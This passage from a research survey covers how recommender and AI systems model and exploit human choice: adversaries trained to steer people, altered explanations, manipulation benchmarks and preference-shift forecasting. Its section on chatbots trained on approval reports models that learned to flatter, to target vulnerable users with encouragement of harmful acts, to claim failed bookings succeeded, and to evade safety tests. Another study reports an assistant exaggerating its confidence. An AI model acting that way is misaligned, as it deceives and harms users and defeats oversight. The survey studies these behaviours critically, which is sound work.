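As p rises to 0.5, sessions get longer and the user gets happier. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer, but their value to her falls. An experiment comparing p = 0.5 with p = 0.8 would show a 27% gain in session length, and the platform would probably adopt the change. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on any manifold of this form, the content that maximises engagement gives the user a value of exactly zero.

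In this model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app, so we can learn something from her visits about their value to her that we can't learn from session length. This information is coarse, because she opens the app whether a visit is worth 3 or 0.1.

### Predicting choices without explaining them

A platform could instead predict choices without inferring preferences, using a model flexible enough to learn people's biases from data. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on 101 people, of whom 34 had depression and 33 had bipolar disorder. Participants pressed one of two buttons to win snacks. One button gave a snack more often than the other, and the better button changed between rounds.

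In standard learning models, a payout raises a button's value, which makes the person more likely to press it again. The healthy participants and those with depression were instead less likely to press a button again after it had just paid out. Two of the standard models can't reproduce this with any parameter setting, so they are misspecified for these people.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier presses and rewards, to predict each person's next press. The network learned the pattern from the data and predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than any of the other models, including one the researchers had designed to allow for the reversal. The large comparison of gambling models by Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues also favoured flexible networks, provided they had enough data.

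Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, extends the approach to psychology experiments in general. It is a language model fine-tuned on about 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did in nearly every experiment.

Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers object that accurate prediction doesn't show that Centaur works as a mind does, noting for example that it can recall far longer strings of digits than people can. Other critics removed the task descriptions from its input and found that it still predicted many of the choices, which suggests that it partly continues patterns in people's earlier answers. The second objection matters more to a platform because those patterns may not hold when the task changes.

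Developers also use language models to simulate users, for instance to try out a product before release. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that simulations can predict survey answers, but it doesn't show that they can predict how people would react to months of a different feed.

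Better prediction doesn't solve the problem of inferring what users want from their choices, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume in their argument that the observer can predict those choices perfectly. A platform can accurately predict that a user will watch another episode, and even use that prediction to help steer her towards one, without being able to infer whether she wants to.

### When a system's own data confirm its mistakes

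Prediction can also fail when the platform changes its policy, because the logs describe how people behaved under the old one. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) studies a seller whose past sales affect demand but who believes that they don't. Suppose that a customer decides each month whether to buy a product, and that her chance of buying depends on the price and on whether she bought it last month. (The numbers are invented.)

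| | Price $2 | Price $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought last month | 90% | 80% |
| Did not buy last month | 10% | 5% |

The seller starts at $2. In the long run the customer buys in half of all months, which brings in an average of $1.00 a month. The seller occasionally tries $3 for a single month. She buys in 42.5% of these tests, which brings in an average of $1.28 a month, so the seller raises the price permanently.

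The higher price of $3 breaks her buying habit more often, and the habit is slow to return. Her purchases fall to 20% of months, and average revenue falls to $0.60 a month. If the seller then tries $2 for a single month, she has only a 26% chance of buying, for an expected revenue of $0.52, so $3 still looks like the better price. The seller keeps charging $3 and earns 40% less than before.

The seller's estimates were accurate for single months under the policy in force at the time, so testing the predictions on a held-out part of the log would not have revealed the problem. A longer test would have, because the lower price earns more by its second month, at $0.62. A later section covers the harder task of estimating how a system changes its users' preferences.

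Economists call this kind of trap a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced. The learner has a model with adjustable parameters θ, but no setting of them matches reality. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, write the best-fitting parameters as a function of the policy π. For a finite set of actions a, the formula is

$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

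Here Q(·|a) is the true distribution of responses to action a, and $Q_\theta$ is the model's. The policy π is an equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to parameters in Θ*(π). The weights π(a) create the trap because the policy determines which data the system collects, and therefore which parameters fit best. The seller's case needs an extended version of this equilibrium concept because past sales also affect the customer's state.

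Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the learner's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Constant experimentation doesn't necessarily help, because the best-fitting parameters are still wrong and depend on the policy.

Some learners never settle on one model. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), a seller has two models of demand, an optimistic one under which a high price is best and a pessimistic one under which a low price is best. Each period the seller picks a model at random, weighted by how plausible each looks so far, and charges the price that is best under it. If both models underestimate how strongly buyers react to price, then for some levels of demand the seller sells less at the high price than either model predicts, which favours the pessimistic model, and more at the low price, which favours the optimistic one. The seller therefore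 keeps switching. If both models overestimate the reaction to price, the seller eventually settles on one price.

Several misspecified learners can also affect one another. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes firms that each fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that maximises predicted profit. The curves leave out competitors' prices, so each firm treats their effect on its sales as random noise. Prices can end up above the competitive level, even though no firm uses a method designed to coordinate them.

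A wrong model can still lead to good decisions. In *Learning Underspecified Models* (2022), a seller fits straight lines to a demand curve that may be far from straight, yet within a reasonable time charges prices as if it knew the true curve. This is plausible because a straight line can approximate a small part of a curve well, and the seller mainly needs to know whether a slightly different price would earn more. Refitting the line can correct for the curve's shape, but it can't account for an influence the model leaves out, such as the customer's buying habit.

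Xu and colleagues apply the theory to chatbots that learn from users' approval. If a chatbot's model cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy, approval of flattering answers counts as evidence that they were correct. In their analysis, flattery can then become a stable equilibrium or alternate with honesty, depending on the rewards. They report that experiments on six families of language models match these predictions. They also conclude that safety depends on a system's prior beliefs and not on the size of its rewards, but this relies on the strong assumption that a language model learns by updating its beliefs within a fixed set of hypotheses.

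## How systems exploit models of human choice

If a user model holds a person's utilities fixed and counts each of her choices as a benefit to her, a system gets the same score for exploiting her as for helping her.

Suppose a platform's model follows the logit rule with β = 1 and assigns leaving the app a utility of 0. The platform tests two changes. The first recommends a video worth 1 to the user, which she watches with probability 0.73. The second starts the next video automatically after a countdown. That video is worth −1 to her, because she will regret staying up for it, but the countdown adds 2 to its pull, so she also watches it with probability 0.73. In both cases, the platform uses the model to infer a utility of 1 and estimates an average benefit to her of 0.73. That estimate is correct for the first change, but the second leaves her 0.73 worse off on average.

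A model that assumes a user's utilities are fixed and her choices benefit her rules out two ways the system could exploit her: changing what she wants, and getting her to act against what she wants. If she watches more videos, the only explanation left is that they suit her better.

### Adding biases to the model

An obvious reply is to put the countdown into the model. If b is the push that a design gives towards watching, then

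$$P(\text{watch}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U+b)}}$$

and only U counts as a benefit. The model can now tell the two changes apart. It also shows what each design would do to a user with U = −1:

| Design | Push b | She watches | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" prompt | −2 | 5% | −0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 27% | −0.27 |
| Countdown | +2 | 73% | −0.73 |

A system that maximises the last column chooses the prompt, while one that maximises viewing chooses the countdown. Both use the same estimate of her bias, so the better model protects her only if the system's objective is one that protects her.

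Exploiting her also takes less information than helping her. A system that helps her needs separate values for U and b, but as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, her choices reveal only their sum without further assumptions. Exploitation requires only a measure of how much more she watches with the countdown, which a platform can get from a randomised test. A richer behavioural model is therefore likely to improve exploitation sooner than it improves help.

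### Training an adversary against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a system can steer people using a model that contains no utilities. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict a person's next action from her earlier actions and what she had seen, using data from people who did an ordinary version of a task. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it, because training against people directly would have taken far too long. The adversary controlled the rewards or images that the network received, and was rewarded when the network behaved as the experimenters wanted.

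The trained adversary then faced new people, recruited online, in three tasks.

In the choice task, a person repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decides which squares will pay. Its goal is to make her prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to place the target's rewards where she was likely to collect them and to use up the other square's rewards while she was choosing the target. One simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary put the other square's rewards on the trials just after those attempts, when that person would miss them.

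The response-inhibition task has 350 trials. People press the space bar when they see a common image and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in a tenth of the trials. The adversary could change only the order of the images and received no information about the person doing the task. People in the training data made more mistakes on rare images later in the task, so the adversary moved more of these images towards the end. It still had to spread them out, since people would probably stay alert through one short cluster.

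In the trust task, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and chooses how much to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the adversary, which acts as trustee and decides how much to return. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The earnings-maximising adversary repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

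| Task | People in training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 484 | 157 | Picked the target 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50% |
| Response inhibition | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, greedy adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a random trustee or the fair adversary |
| Trust, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random trustee or the greedy adversary |

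All four effects were statistically significant. The trust results fit the argument about objectives particularly well, because both adversaries trained against the same network and differed only in their reward.

An adversary had little effect when its model of the user was wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard model of learning from payouts. It got simulated Q-learners to pick the target 73% of the time, but got the network trained on people to pick it only 58% of the time. In the reverse test, the adversary trained against that network got Q-learners to pick the target 55% of the time.

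Steering people did not always harm them in these experiments. In the choice task, someone who always picked the target would collect 25 rewards, the same number as someone who always picked the other square, so a preference for the target needn't reduce a person's rewards. The greedy trustee, by contrast, profited at the investor's expense. The stakes were tiny, and the adversary had complete control over what people experienced, which few platforms have. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in a statement from his employer, the Australian science agency CSIRO (2021).

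An adversary also tends to push people into situations that are rare in the training data, where the network predicts their choices less accurately. This may partly explain why the choice adversary reached 76% against its own network but only 70% against new people, although the two groups of people may simply have differed.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted much smaller networks, with four hidden units, to behaviour in the choice and response-inhibition tasks. They looked at where a person's preference settles when an action goes unrewarded. With the adversary, this resting point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, reversing the preference. People's resting points before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had started close to indifferent.

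George and colleagues propose this as an audit, in which an inspector fits a small network to each user's log and flags unusual drift. The audit would need a reliable estimate of normal drift, but real feeds change people's behaviour for many other reasons. An adversary could also use the same measurement to choose which users to target.

Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for people in such tests. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) put language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in the human role in the choice and trust tasks. The models had different weaknesses, so a system that fails to exploit one simulated user may still succeed with another, or with a person.

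### Altered explanations

The same method works on a more familiar kind of decision. Many decision aids explain their recommendations, usually with a score for each fact in the case that shows how far that fact pushed the recommendation one way or the other. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tested whether a model of how people read these scores could be used to change their decisions.

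Each participant did one of four tasks, judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a text is biased, or whether a text is toxic. Li and Yin first collected decisions from between 42 and 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It predicted 65% to 79% of the decisions correctly. They then searched for scores that the network predicted would make a chosen decision more likely. The scores still had to favour the original recommendation on balance, and the search didn't require access to the system that made the recommendation.

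In the harmful version, the altered explanations pushed people towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, or towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The two text tasks had similar targets. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw these explanations, and other participants saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positive rates and, separately, in false negative rates.

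Altered explanations had a significant effect in three of the eight comparisons. They increased the difference in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the difference in false negatives in the bias task. The toxicity result was borderline. In the bias task, the network was accurate enough to shift people's decisions even though it was wrong about a third of them.

Li and Yin then reversed the goal. They combined people's independent judgements with the system's recommendations to estimate the right answer in each case, then altered the explanations to push people towards it. Accuracy rose significantly in three tasks but not in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

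In both versions, participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Each participant saw only one kind, so the ratings show that the altered explanations looked normal, but not whether people would have noticed a switch halfway through. Even the helpful explanations were false, in that they no longer described how the system had reached its recommendation.

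### Clicks from understanding and clicks from manipulation

A recommender that gets more clicks may have learned what users like or how to get them to click on other things. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark called Mirror to test which has happened. It uses simulated users because the test requires knowing what they would have chosen without the recommender.

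Mirror first shows each simulated user every item alone and records the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. It then trains a recommender on logged data, lets it interact with the same users, and measures the click-through rate C and the share F of clicks that go to favourites. For comparison, it computes $C_0$ and $F_0$ for a ranking that follows the user's initial preferences. The manipulation score is

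$$M = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_0 - F}{F_0 + F},\,0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C - C_0}{C_0 + C},\,0\right\}\right)$$

It equals 1 when the recommender neither lowers the favourites' share nor raises clicks, and it can't exceed e², or about 7.4.

Among algorithms that got more clicks, a smaller share of those clicks generally went to users' favourite items. In single slates, the effect was strongest for algorithms that consider how the items in a list affect each other. One of these exploited a comparison bias, in which people choose an item more readily after seeing a similar but worse one beside it. This was possible because the recommender used a more realistic model of choice than the plain logit rule. Under that rule, a worse item can't make the one beside it more attractive, so a recommender that planned with it could not have predicted the benefit.

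Zhu and colleagues also varied the training data, mixing logs from a policy that followed users' initial preferences with logs from one that only maximised clicks. Recommenders trained on a larger share of click-maximising logs were more manipulative. This suggests that a platform's recommender could learn manipulation from an older system's logs without anyone choosing it.

The score has a weakness. Suppose a user clicks on an average of two items in a slate of ten, and 60% of those clicks are on favourites. Under a new ranking, she clicks on an average of three, and 40% are on favourites. The score is exp(0.2 + 0.2), or 1.49, although she still clicks on 1.2 favourites on average. The extra clicks are all on other items, which could mean that the recommender wasted her time or helped her discover something.

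Zhu and colleagues also assume that behaviour reflects a person's preferences at that moment. Showing an item alone removes the influence of neighbouring items, but the user can still act on impulse. If she would click on a lurid headline with nothing else on the screen, the headline counts as a favourite. The benchmark therefore detects manipulation through the arrangement of items much better than manipulation through their content.

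### Chatbots trained on approval

A system can exploit people without anyone writing down a user model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, a training method with a reference point borrowed from prospect theory. The language model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start.

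They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could earn a good rating:

- In therapy conversations, users want approval for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
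- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and give better ratings later if they do it and enjoy it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In all four cases, the reward counts approval as a benefit, the same assumption that made the countdown look like a better video.

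Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy users immune to flattery. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This gained approval from the vulnerable users without losing approval from the other 98%, as treating everyone this way would have done. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find, on average, only about two with vulnerable users.

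Two attempted remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to flag the manipulative chatbots.

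Targeting was probably easier in the simulations than it would be in practice. Another language model wrote the vulnerable users' backgrounds and was told to imply that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations are unrealistic and that the simulated ratings represent only some real users. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they can't be used to estimate how often deployed chatbots manipulate users this way.

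Researchers can also measure a language model's beliefs about its user directly. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) casts a language model as an assistant that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not the model succeeds. Before each task, the model reports high or low confidence. The simulated user follows an exact rule, updating her beliefs with Bayes' theorem and delegating whenever that has the higher expected payoff. If success is worth 10, the fee is 2 and doing the task herself takes 5 worth of effort, she delegates when she thinks the model's chance of success is above 70%.

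Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty isn't an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the assistant would lose nothing by making a false report.

The researchers told the language model its true chance of success, so it couldn't misreport through ignorance. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Its choices were consistent with its stated expectations 95% of the time, but those expectations were wrong. When the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, the payoffs the model stated implied a delegation probability of only 0.68. The model also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure.

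These errors made the language model exaggerate less often. Where theory predicts that a self-interested assistant would always exaggerate, it did so 72% of the time, and Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to its pessimism about the user. A language model that predicted this user more accurately would presumably exaggerate more. Because the user was a formula, the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to exaggerated confidence, or whether the language model would misjudge them in the same way.

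In the simulation, a user who took the assistant's exaggerated reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from an honest assistant. Of that loss, 71% was unrecoverable even for a user who knew exactly how the assistant exaggerated, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

### Persuasion trials with real people

Chatbots can change real people's attitudes and donations, at least in the short term. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In another trial, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus,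 14.7 more than the canvassers did.

These effects are large, and the second involves real money. But the canvassers had to work by text, which may not suit skills they learned in other settings. The trials also measured persuasion, which can be entirely open. One tactic studied was giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and someone who donates more after learning them may have made a better decision by her own standards.

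Persuasion matters most here when it is effective and its aim is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs during everyday requests for advice. The changes were measurable but short-term. The paper builds on that design to study whether an interface that exposes a chatbot's tactics can weaken the effect.

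### What counts as manipulation

These studies define manipulation differently. Zhu and colleagues count any change in preferences that increases a platform's revenue, whether or not anyone intended it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* counts only covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares earlier definitions and finds that they draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

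A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action, through the person's state, to the reward. The countdown lies on such a path. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A program with random settings could also behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

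The concept of intent is meant to distinguish systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. By this definition, a system can have intent without having a mind. One test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

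Intent is an awkward criterion for simple systems. A definition of it that Henry Ashton modelled on criminal law requires, among other things, that the system can observe when the intended result occurs. The adversary in the response-inhibition task couldn't observe people's mistakes once it faced real people, so it arguably didn't intend them, even though training had selected its behaviour for causing them.

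Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and it matters because people can't consent to or resist an influence they don't know about. It is hard to measure, since asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. The definition may also be too broad, because few people understand how any recommender works.

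Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Comparing a person with her earlier self doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. The next section discusses how to estimate those changes. Some covert influence also seems beneficial. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, but critics object that even this bypasses people's judgement. Li and Yin's helpful explanations also raise the question of whether beneficial influence is acceptable when it bypasses judgement.

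A model of choice can express only some of this:

| Criterion | What a choice model can express | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | How much a system's reward rises when it influences the user | The rest of the training process |
| Intent | The effects that a planner could have foreseen | How the system selects its actions |
| Covertness | Nothing, unless it includes the user's beliefs about the system | Whether those beliefs are accurate |
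| Harm | A loss of utility, if the model separates utility from choice | Evidence for that separation, and a baseline |

The fixed-utility model does worst, since it can't represent harm through changed preferences or through choices against the user's interests. Its one advantage is that it can act as a safeguard. Carroll and colleagues describe making a system plan as if its actions couldn't affect certain parts of a person's state, which hides any incentive to change them. A system that plans with fixed utilities treats preferences this way, so it won't plan to change them. The safeguard doesn't work for systems that learn from real reactions by trial and error, as the chatbots trained on approval did, because influencing users can raise their reward whether or not a model represents that influence.

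Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines several of the criteria. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

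A choice model can help establish one of these conditions because it can estimate what a person would have chosen without the technique. It can't establish that the technique impaired the person's ability to decide, or that the harm was significant. An hour of unwanted videos in one evening probably isn't significant harm to a person, even if a platform does this to millions of people.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to behaviour that a system learned without anyone planning it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which predates the Act's final text, proposes interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness. It uses "intent" as Carroll and colleagues do, in a sense that does not require a mind. On that reading, a chatbot that systematically lies about failed bookings could count as acting purposefully even if its developer only wanted satisfied customers. The Act's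 recitals, which guide its interpretation, support a similar reading, since they state that the provider need not have intended the harm.

The clause on vulnerabilities may not cover the users whom the simulated therapist targeted. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and neither trait is on the Act's list.

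## Predicting how a system will change its users' preferences

A choice rule describes a single pick from one slate. The logit rule takes the utilities and the precision β as given, and the pick doesn't change them. Showing a user only cooking videos for a year limits what she can watch, but in such a model it can't change her preferences.

Engineers can refit the rule every month, but this only detects a change after it has happened, and the result is ambiguous. Suppose a user picks cooking over football 73% of the time in January and 88% in June. Since choice data can't separate β from the scale of utility, she may prefer cooking more strongly than before or just be choosing more consistently. Either way, the engineers can't tell whether the feed caused the change or what another feed would have done.

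Predicting how a system will change a user's preferences requires a transition rule, which computes her next preferences from her current ones and what she has just seen. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which differ even on whether a repetitive feed makes people like its content more or less.

### Attraction, boredom and chosen tastes

Under biased assimilation, people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's preferences by a list of numbers $p_t$ and an item by a list $q_t$, both scaled to length 1. Her liking for the item is $p_t^\top q_t$, which runs from −1 to 1. After she sees it, her preferences become

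$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1}\rVert}$$

where η sets how impressionable she is.

As an invented example, let her liking be 0.6 for pure cooking videos and 0.8 for pure football videos, let η be 0.2, and suppose the platform shows her only cooking. The first video adds 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, to the cooking number, which gives 0.72 and 0.80. Dividing both by 1.076 restores the length to 1 and leaves her at 0.67 and 0.74. Repeating the step gives:

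| Cooking videos seen | Liking for cooking | Liking for football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

Her liking for football falls although she has seen no football. This happens because the rescaling keeps the total of her tastes fixed, so a rise in one lowers the others. A real person might come to like cooking without liking football any less.

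The sign of a user's initial liking decides which way the preference moves. Two users who start at +0.1 and −0.1 for cooking end up at +0.97 and −0.97 after the same twenty videos. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work by Hązła and colleagues showing that when everyone in an audience sees the same content, even if a random process picks it, the audience almost surely splits into two opposed camps in the long run.

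This makes it nearly trivial for a platform to maximise liking, because it can pick any video the user likes at all and keep showing her that kind. In the example, the total shortfall from a perfect score of 1 per video is only about 1.8, however many videos she watches. A platform can therefore score well without learning what suited her to begin with.

Dean and Morgenstern also ask how to make recommendations without changing the user's preferences. In the example, alternating cooking and football videos keeps her preferences near 0.6 for cooking and 0.8 for football, because each football video undoes the effect of a cooking video. A feed that showed more football because she prefers it would gradually erase her interest in cooking. Their algorithm finds a mix that keeps preferences roughly constant, provided the catalogue is varied enough. However, it requires her initial preferences,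 and a platform learns those from her reactions to recommendations that are already changing them.

Boredom has the opposite effect. Suppose a cooking video is worth 1 to her when she isn't bored. Each one she watches adds 0.3 to her boredom, and half of the earlier boredom wears off every day. If she watches one each evening, their values are 1, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.48, levelling off at 0.40. A week without cooking videos restores almost all of the original value. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) mentions a related model by Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica, in which an option becomes more valuable the longer it goes unchosen.

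Both processes can occur in one person, with boredom setting in over an evening and attraction over months. If her clicks on cooking fall, she may be bored for now or may have lost interest for good. To find out, the platform would have to stop showing cooking for a while and then try again.

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people as partly choosing their tastes. A person adopts a worldview, which determines how she judges her experiences. She evaluates a possible new worldview by considering what she would do if she held it, then judging that action with weight κ on her current worldview and 1 − κ on the new one. A low κ means a flexible mindset. (This weight is λ in the paper, where it is unrelated to loss aversion.)

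Suppose someone who loves documentaries gets a value of 2 from them and nothing from short clips. If she came to love clips instead, she would get 3 from them. With a weight of κ = 0.9 on her current tastes, switching is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3 to her, so she keeps her current tastes. But if the platform offers documentaries so poor that they are worth only 0.2 to her, switching becomes the better choice, and the platform has changed her tastes by making the old ones less rewarding.

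In this theory, unlike in biased assimilation, expectations affect whether a person's preferences change. A believable promise of better documentaries next month might prevent the switch, even before she has watched one. Bernheim and colleagues also prove that someone who wrongly expects each new worldview to be permanent can't cycle between worldviews, and settles on one after a finite number of changes.

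Habit is another possible source of change. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who combine a habitual system, which repeats actions that were rewarded, with a goal-directed system, which plans ahead. When most content was addictive, an engagement-maximising recommender led most of these users into addiction-like behaviour. Adding a second module, rewarded when users avoided content, reduced this behaviour, but many users eventually left the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use. The simulation took the addictiveness of content as an input, so it can't be used to estimate how much addictive content real platforms carry.

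A system can also shift preferences without modelling how they change. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that treats users' preferences as fixed, although they drift towards whatever it recommends. The recommender can still learn what users like under some conditions, but it can polarise them if it seldom tries alternatives to its best guess.

### Forecasts for a policy that nobody has deployed

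The transition rule for real users is unknown. Carroll and colleagues propose learning it from a platform's log, then forecasting how a new policy would affect users before anyone deploys it.

Changes in users' preferences are hard to predict because the log records only their clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Although their logs are identical, Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. Because preferences are not observed, Carroll and colleagues treat them as part of a hidden state and assume that the choice rule connecting them to clicks is known.

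Their model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. It reads a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability for each set of preferences u that she might have next. The choice rule then converts these into probabilities for her next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the log as probable as possible. Without the fixed choice rule, the network could predict clicks using internal numbers that can't be interpreted as preferences. Even with the rule, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

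To forecast how a new policy would change a user's preferences, the method starts from her real history. The network predicts her next preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the method draws a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities. It adds the slate and the choice to her history and repeats the process. Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of her preferences at each later step.

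Carroll and colleagues tested the forecasts on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each video and each user's preferences are directions on a circle, and a user values a video more the closer its direction is to that of her preferences. The users' preferences start near 130° and change according to an adapted version of chosen preferences, with a weight of 0.9 on their current tastes. Users expect future slates to exaggerate the proportions of the latest one. For example, after a slate with 60% cooking and 40% football, a user would expect later slates to have 77% cooking.

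The network had no access to these transition rules. Carroll and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, held back 2,500 for validation, and trained the network on the rest. On the held-back histories, the network's predictions were almost as good as exact calculations that used the true rules. Its predictions remained good when the assumed choice rule had moderately wrong values of β, but got worse with larger errors. Errors in the choice rule also made the network worse at predicting clicks, and a real platform could check those predictions.

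The network also forecast fairly accurately how preferences would evolve under a recommender that picks slates at random. This was a rather easy test, because in half of the training histories the policy showed the same evenly mixed slate four times out of five. Forecasts would be harder for a policy unlike any in the log, and a platform most needs such forecasts before it deploys a new policy.

### Safe shifts and a penalty for the rest

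Predicting how preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is acceptable. To judge that without defining bad changes directly, Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to do much harm, and treat any large departure from them as suspect.

In one safe shift, the user keeps her initial preferences $u_0$. The other is the "natural" change that would have happened anyway. Ideally, this would be how her tastes developed if she could see and consider all content for herself. Carroll and colleagues approximate it with her preferences under the random recommender, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$.

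However, random slates aren't neutral under every transition rule. Under biased assimilation, random content alone can polarise an audience, and this method would treat that polarisation as natural. The next section discusses the separate question of which preferences should count.

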